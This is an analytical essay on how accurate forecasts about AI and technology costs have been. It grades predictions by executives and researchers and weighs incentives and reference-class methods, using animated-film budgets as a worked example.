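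The small share of work done with AI helps to explain why the economy has stayed calm while AI has progressed quickly. If AI helps with 5.7% of work tasks and cuts the time they take by a quarter, it saves about 1.4% of working time. Firms would struggle to notice that, and some workers would spend the time on something else. Even if the share reached 18% by 2030, as the panel forecasts, AI would save only about 4.5% of working time at the same rate.

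AI companies' revenue does not measure how much their customers save. OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in $100 billion a year by July, which raises their customers' costs unless AI saves them at least as much elsewhere. Customers presumably think it is worth it, and some of them are probably right. But the sum is about 0.1% of world output. Second Thoughts calls AI revenue extremely high for such a young technology and extremely low for one that does so well on benchmarks.

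### Loud claims and fixed questions

Company leaders look much worse when judged only by famous predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By 15 August, five of its 12 had reached their date and only one had come true, a forecast by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses were Hinton's about radiologists and all three from company leaders: Amodei's about 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year.

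The AI Forecast Ledger's front page names no owner. It gives a grading rule and dated evidence for each claim. Two AI models check the verdicts, and one of them is Grok, made by Musk's own company. In early September the Ledger still had one success in five, but it listed three open forecasts as on track, up from one.

The forecasts that get the most press are a biased sample. If 100 executives each guess when AI will do some job, and their guesses vary a lot but are right on average, journalists will mostly report the earliest few, because "next year" makes a better headline than "in a decade". Nearly all of those will be too early, even though the average guess was accurate.

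Scoring by hit or miss is also harsh on forecasts that are a little early. If ten leaders each predict six months and each event takes nine, a list like the Ledger's records ten failures, while the AI Futures Project's method would give them a pace of 67%. The Ledger's harsher standard may be more relevant for an investor or a worker who has to decide by a certain date.

Some lists of predictions include almost no successes because of how they are compiled. According to its *Methodology & scope*, the Boys Who Cried AI archive includes predictions whose date has passed if events have refuted them or the forecaster has retracted them, along with some prominent ones that are still open. These criteria don't appear to cover predictions that came true on time, so the archive can't show how often AI predictions fail.

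The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the following year and later grades them itself. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. But forecasters who write and grade their own questions can choose easy ones and grade them generously. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that some of what "AI 2027" described for 2025 was already true when they published it.

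The wording of a forecast can also affect whether it is judged accurate. The Ledger marks Altman's claim about agents in 2025 as a miss. "AI 2027" predicted that agents that year would work more like employees, saving hours on some programming jobs but bungling other tasks, and its authors judged that prediction broadly accurate.

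## Which incentives and which comparisons go with accurate forecasts

One popular explanation for failed forecasts is that sellers exaggerate. Another is that people, whatever they stand to gain, forecast abilities well and the cost of finished products badly. The table allows a rough test of both, with 14 forecasts whose results are at least approximately known and one that isn't due yet.

| Forecaster | Stake | Quantity forecast | Horizon | Result |
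|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss, 1954 | Clear: ran the US nuclear programme | Price of electricity | A generation | Far too optimistic |
| US utilities, 1966–77 | Clear: were building the reactors | Cost of a finished reactor | Years of construction | Too optimistic: final cost about three times the estimate |
| Brooks, 1986 | None obvious | Productivity gain from any one programming tool | 10 years | Right: no tool brought a tenfold gain |
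| Climate modellers, about 2010 | None obvious | Cost of installing solar power | 10 years | Too cautious: 2.6% a year projected, 15% actual |
| Wind specialists, 2015 | Mixed | Cost of wind power | About 5 years | Too cautious: costs fell below their low case |
| Hinton, 2016 | None obvious | Software that reads scans better than radiologists | 5 years, perhaps 10 | Too optimistic by about 5 years |
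| Russo, 2023 | Clear: on AI companies' boards | A fully AI-generated film | 2 years | About right, or a year early |
| Katzenberg, 2023 | Clear: technology investor | Labour or time for a top animated film | 3 years | Far too optimistic: forecast a 90% cut |
| AI researchers, 2024 | None obvious | AI solving a famous mathematics problem | About 30 years | Too cautious: it took 21 months |
| Altman, 2025 | Clear: sells AI | Price of a given level of AI | Each year | About right: forecast tenfold, measured 5- to 13-fold |
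| Amodei, 2025 | Clear: sells AI | AI's share of code | 3–6 months | Too optimistic: 8–12 months late at his own company |
| 16 programmers, 2025 | None obvious | Time AI would save on their own tasks | Hours | Too optimistic: forecast 24% less time, took 19% more |
| Siemiatkowski, 2025 | Clear: preparing to sell shares | Klarna's headcount | 1 year | On course after four months |
| Superforecasters, 2025 | None obvious | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | About 16 months | Too cautious: passed by July 2026 |
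| Executives at 6,000 firms, 2025–26 | Small: answers were confidential | Jobs at their own firms | 3 years | Not due: forecast a 0.7% fall |

### Testing the two explanations

The seven people with a clear stake leaned towards optimism. Four were too optimistic, three were about right and none was too cautious. Of the other seven, two were too optimistic, one was right and four were too cautious.

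The energy experts and the executives in the private survey were equally cautious, which counts against the idea that insiders naturally exaggerate. But both groups were answering researchers' questions, not talking to investors, so they had little to gain from being believed. Their caution therefore doesn't count against the idea that people sound more optimistic when they have an audience worth persuading.

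What was being forecast explains accuracy better than the forecaster's stake in the outcome, which doesn't explain why Altman and Russo were about right while Katzenberg and the utilities were so far off. Five of the forecasts are about the cost or labour of a finished product, and all five were badly wrong. Strauss, the utilities and Katzenberg were too optimistic, and the wind specialists and climate modellers were too cautious. Brooks avoided the problem by forecasting that nothing dramatic would happen, and Siemiatkowski was forecasting something he largely controls.

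Forecasts of abilities can be wrong even when the forecasters have no obvious reason to shade them. The AI researchers had none, and they missed by 28 years. Hinton's missed forecast was also of an ability. The people who forecast abilities well were mostly close to the companies building the newest models, and they were looking only a year or two ahead. The forecasts of finished costs mostly looked three or more years ahead, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy between forecasts of abilities and forecasts of costs.

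Fourteen cases are too few to settle whether having a stake in the outcome affects how cautious a forecast is. All four "too cautious" forecasts came from people without a clear stake, which would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time if stake and caution were unrelated. That result depends heavily on individual cases. Some of the wind specialists' employers had an interest in the answer, and if that row is moved to the group with a clear stake, a split at least as lopsided as the new one would happen by chance 17% of the time. If the row stays put and Steve Ballmer, whose pessimism about the iPhone suited Microsoft, is added, the figure is 10%. The cases also aren't independent, since most of the recent ones come from the same AI boom. A longer table chosen by fixed rules might well give a different answer.

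### What research outside AI has found

Studies with thousands of forecasts give firmer evidence about incentives. The survey of finance chiefs by Ben-David and colleagues is useful because the executives had almost nothing to gain from being believed. Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, Duke University asked them to forecast the American stock market's return over the next year and give an 80% range, and they didn't have to give their names.

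The average executive's range for the market's return was 14.5 percentage points wide, but judging by past returns, it should have been about 42 points. An executive who expected 6% would typically have given a range of about −1% to 13%, when −15% to 27% would have been realistic. Only 3.4% of the executives gave ranges wider than 42 points. Even in the calmest quarters, the market's return fell within the executives' ranges only 59% of the time, not the 80% they claimed.

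Only 5–8% of those invited replied, so the sample may be unrepresentative, though Ben-David and colleagues cite a similar result for Japanese chief executives. They also mention a theory that overconfident managers end up in charge because they take big risks, which get them either promoted or fired, while more careful managers stay in the middle ranks.

Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual finance chiefs over 12 years. The executives' forecasts were right on average, with no bias towards optimism. They widened their forecast ranges after a miss, but the ranges remained far too narrow.

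Publicity is a different incentive. Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, start from a puzzle about economists who forecast growth. The average of all their forecasts is public and beats nearly every individual, so why doesn't everyone just copy it? The researchers' answer is that employers pay partly for accuracy and partly for attention, and the press gives its attention to whoever was closest. In their model, a forecaster who predicts x can expect to earn

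base pay − s(µ − x)² + b × P × f(x)/n(x)

Here µ is the average outcome everyone expects, f(x) is the probability that x happens, and n(x) is the number of forecasters who have picked x. P is the value of the publicity, which the winners share. The weights s and b measure how much the employer cares about accuracy and attention, respectively.

Suppose 50 forecasters agree that growth has a 40% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance each of being 1% or 3%, and a 10% chance each of being 0% or 4%. Suppose also that they care only about attention, a prize split equally among those who forecast correctly. If all 50 say 2%, each expects 0.4/50 of the prize, or 0.8%. A forecaster who switches to 4% has a 10% chance of winning all of it. People keep switching until 20 say 2%, ten each say 1% and 3%, and five each say 0% and 4%, when everyone expects 2% of the prize. A fifth of the forecasters then publish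 extreme numbers, although all 50 believe the same thing.

The researchers tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of American growth from 129 firms between 1976 and 1995. Forecasters at industrial companies, who mostly advise their own managers, differed from the average forecast by 0.37 percentage points. Independent forecasters, whose business depends on their reputation, differed by 0.82 points and also had the largest errors. Of the 38 firms with long records, only one beat the average forecast over the whole period. Four had beaten it in the first ten years, but none of those four did so again in the following nine, so past success was a poor guide to later accuracy.

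None of the main groups of firms consistently strayed in one direction. A need for attention can explain why forecasts are bold, but not why they are optimistic, and a critic who calls AI a fraud may be responding to the same incentive as a founder who promises miracles. Laster and colleagues do mention one study, by Takatoshi Ito in 1990, in which forecasts of the yen–dollar exchange rate leaned towards whatever would help the forecaster's employer. AI companies are more like the importers and exporters in Ito's study, since they clearly gain if people expect the technology to be powerful and cheap.

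For his best-known research, Tetlock collected some 82,000 predictions from 284 experts over about 20 years. According to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment* he typically gave them three possible outcomes, such as growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and asked them to rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. The experts did only slightly better than random guessing, Marquette University Law School reports, and neither long experience nor access to classified information helped much. Fame was the only consistent predictor of accuracy, and the better-known experts did worse.

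Philip Tetlock says in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that experts who want media attention shouldn't sound unsure. Events that his experts considered 90% certain happened about 70% of the time. In a passage from the book quoted by Stafforini, Tetlock gives a correlation of 0.28 between balanced thinking and staying out of the public eye, a weak link that accounts for about 8% of the variation. He thinks the influence runs both ways, because journalists prefer confident people and confident people seek out journalists.

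Economist Bryan Caplan objects in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, on Bet On It, that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for "chimps", meaning random guessers. Experts would look much better if the test included easy questions that laypeople get wrong. This probably applies to AI too. In 2023, an animator would have found it easy to say whether studios would still need large crews in 2026, but most newspaper readers might not have.

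### What executives say about AI in public

Transcripts of listed companies' quarterly calls with investors show how executives talk about AI when the share price is at stake. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) searched about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 American firms for sentences about productivity and sorted those sentences with a language model. About 95% of the sentences that linked AI to productivity were about future gains, compared with roughly three quarters of the other productivity sentences. About 95% of the AI sentences also described productivity as rising, compared with 75% of the others.

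In the private survey, by contrast, most executives reported no effect on productivity so far. Both findings can be true, because an executive who expects a small gain can truthfully tell investors that AI will raise productivity, and investors may imagine a much bigger gain. Fortune (2026) similarly compares the survey with 374 large companies that had mentioned AI on their calls, mostly in positive terms.

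Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared what 721 American firms outside the technology industry said about AI with what they did from 2016 to 2024. He counted AI terms in executives' prepared remarks and had ChatGPT pick out the passages about the firm's own current investment in AI. He then used employees' online résumés to work out what share of each firm's jobs involved AI.

Firms that talked more about AI than others also employed more AI staff, largely because big, rich firms did more of both. Before 2019, when a firm began talking about AI more than it used to, its AI hiring rose over the next two years, but later increases in talk weren't followed by a rise in hiring.

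Li also tested whether firms talk more about AI when their chief executives, through large holdings of shares and options, gain more from a rising share price. After ChatGPT came out, firms run by the fifth of chief executives with the most to gain increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than firms run by the fifth with the least. AI hiring hardly differed between the two groups. In a later poster on the same project, Li reports that firms talked about AI much more on calls held within a week of selling new shares, again without hiring more. The share price also rose about seven times as much in response to AI talk on those calls as on other calls.

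This is the best evidence that sellers overstate, though it has gaps. A firm can use AI heavily by buying tools, without hiring anyone whose résumé mentions AI. Li measured claims about investment, not forecasts of cost, and he left out the technology companies that make the boldest forecasts. The St. Louis Fed cites research in which firms that spoke positively about AI did invest much more by 2025, mainly because the largest technology firms were building data centres. Counting words may also miss some exaggeration. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of Chinese firms, points out that a company can write a sober report and exaggerate in its slides.

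### Filings and interviews

American law treats forecasts differently depending on who makes them and where. Since 1995 the U.S. Code has given companies that file regular public reports a "safe harbor" for forecasts. An investor who sues over a failed forecast loses if the company labelled it as a forecast and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The protection also covers spoken forecasts if the speaker adds a short caution and says where to find the written warnings. The law doesn't require anyone to update a forecast that is no longer accurate.

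The safe harbor doesn't cover false statements about the past, so an executive runs less legal risk by promising that AI will halve costs than by claiming that it already has. This might explain some of the future tense on the calls, but it can't explain all of it, because the same law applies to talk about productivity that doesn't involve AI.

The safe harbor doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. In *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, the law professor Amanda Rose says that, unsurprisingly, companies making such a sale don't share their projections. Anthropic's October 2026 filing gave Claude's share of code contributions in September, a figure about the past. Anthropic also warned investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and about Amodei's own reputation, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*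 (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible and was playing down the danger.

In March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code. His company, Anthropic, filed no public reports at the time, and he was talking about programming in general, not Anthropic's profits. Other rules against fraud applied, but a lawsuit over the remark would have been very unlikely. Katzenberg's forecast about film-making was even less like a promise to shareholders.

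A filing is therefore a better source than an interview for what a company has already done, but not necessarily a better forecast. Lawyers add warnings to filings because leaving one out can cost far more than including it, so incentives also partly explain a long list of risks.

### How to use a reference class, and where it goes wrong

Someone who can't judge a forecaster's motives can ignore the forecaster and look at similar cases, a method called reference-class forecasting. It grew out of work in the 1970s by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on decisions under uncertainty. Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for planners, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first practical use, on transport projects.

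Suppose a city plans a tram line for $500 million. The planners find ten comparable lines and list how far each went over budget: 0, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 45, 60, 80 and 120%. The median is 35%, so the best single forecast is $675 million. If the city wants an 80% chance of staying within its budget, it should set aside $800 million, because eight of the ten lines overran by 60% or less. This method doesn't require the planners to work out why the earlier lines overran or whether their manager is better than the others.

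The corrections can be large. Collins says in *The outside view* that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%. Collins also says that decision-makers have used the method for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. Both still opened years late and over budget, so the method doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, note that questions remain about the method's validity and where it applies. For AI, the most difficult question is which cases belong in the class. A narrow class, such as trams in hilly cities, may contain three projects, while a broad one, such as all construction, may contain thousands that have little to do with trams. Transport planners have a database of finished projects to draw on, but nobody has a database of products before and after the arrival of a tool like AI. A forecaster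 therefore has to borrow a class from somewhere else, and the choice can determine the forecast.

### What will an animated film cost in three years?

Someone who read Katzenberg's forecast in November 2023 and wanted to estimate what a $100 million animated film would cost in November 2026, after inflation, could have used at least three kinds of evidence.

Cost curves for standard goods give a yearly rate of decline that can be applied to the film's cost for three years. The median technology in Farmer and Lafond's list got about 7% cheaper a year, and at that rate the film would cost $80 million after three years. It would cost $23 million at the rate for transistors and $8 million at the rate for genome sequencing.

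Experience with earlier film tools suggests that costs could rise instead. Between 1995 and 2010, the budgets of the *Toy Story* films rose by about 11% a year after inflation, even though computers got cheaper. Three more years at that rate would bring the film's budget to $136 million.

The price of AI was a third guide. OpenAI had cut the price of its best model from $37.50 to $15 per million tokens in the eight months to November 2023. Applying that rate of decline to the whole film gives $1.6 million, but this confuses the unit price of AI with the cost of producing a film.

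The price of AI is useful for forecasting only alongside the share of the budget exposed to AI. Suppose AI is nearly free and making the pictures accounts for 55% of the budget, as in the invented film used earlier to test Katzenberg's forecast. If AI replaces 90% of that work, the film costs about $51 million. If it only makes artists 30% faster, the film costs $87 million. A film due in November 2026 would also have been well under way by the time good tools arrived. If the artists worked 30% faster for only the second half of the work, the film would cost $94 million.

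| Comparison used in November 2023 | $100 million film three years later |
|---|---|
| AI token price, applied to the whole film | $1.6 million |
| Genome sequencing | $8 million |
| Katzenberg's 90%, read as a cost | $10 million |
| Transistors | $23 million |
| AI replaces 90% of the picture-making | $51 million |
| Median technology | $80 million |
| AI makes artists 30% faster | $87 million |
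| The same, for half of the production | $94 million |
| *Toy Story* budgets, 1995–2010 | $136 million |

The actual change in cost has to be estimated, because nobody publishes like-for-like prices for animated films. The two DreamWorks films compared earlier imply a fall of about 7% a year up to 2025, and *Toy Story* budgets fell by about 1% a year between 2010 and 2026. Over three years, those rates would take a $100 million film to between $80 million and $97 million. They are averages over about 15 years, so costs could have fallen faster since 2023, but the budgets studios reported in 2025 and 2026 show no sign of a collapse.

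The three answers inside that range are the median technology and the two in which AI only speeds artists up. The median technology is probably in the range by luck, since a film has little in common with polyester or a black-and-white television. The calculations with an exposed share at least describe how a film gets made, but they depended on a guess about how much work AI would replace, and a reasonable person in 2023 could have guessed 90%. The *Toy Story* class gave too high a figure, but correctly implied that costs would not collapse.

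Someone who didn't know which comparison to trust could have left out Katzenberg's figure and taken the median of the other eight answers, about $66 million. That is too low by roughly a fifth to a third, but much closer than $10 million. The median depends on which comparisons are on the list, though, and adding two more from electronics would have lowered it to about $37 million.

Of the 66 technologies, only genome sequencing had a long-run rate of cost decline fast enough for a 90% drop in three years. Judging by that base rate, a forecast like Katzenberg's had perhaps a one or two percent chance of being right. A forecaster with special knowledge can reasonably assign a higher probability, but Katzenberg knew more about animation than about AI.

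One film can't show which comparison is best in general. The "30% faster" assumption that works for animated features would have been badly wrong for office typesetting after 1985. A proper test would choose the comparison classes in advance and then hindcast dozens of finished products, as Nagy and colleagues did for standard goods.
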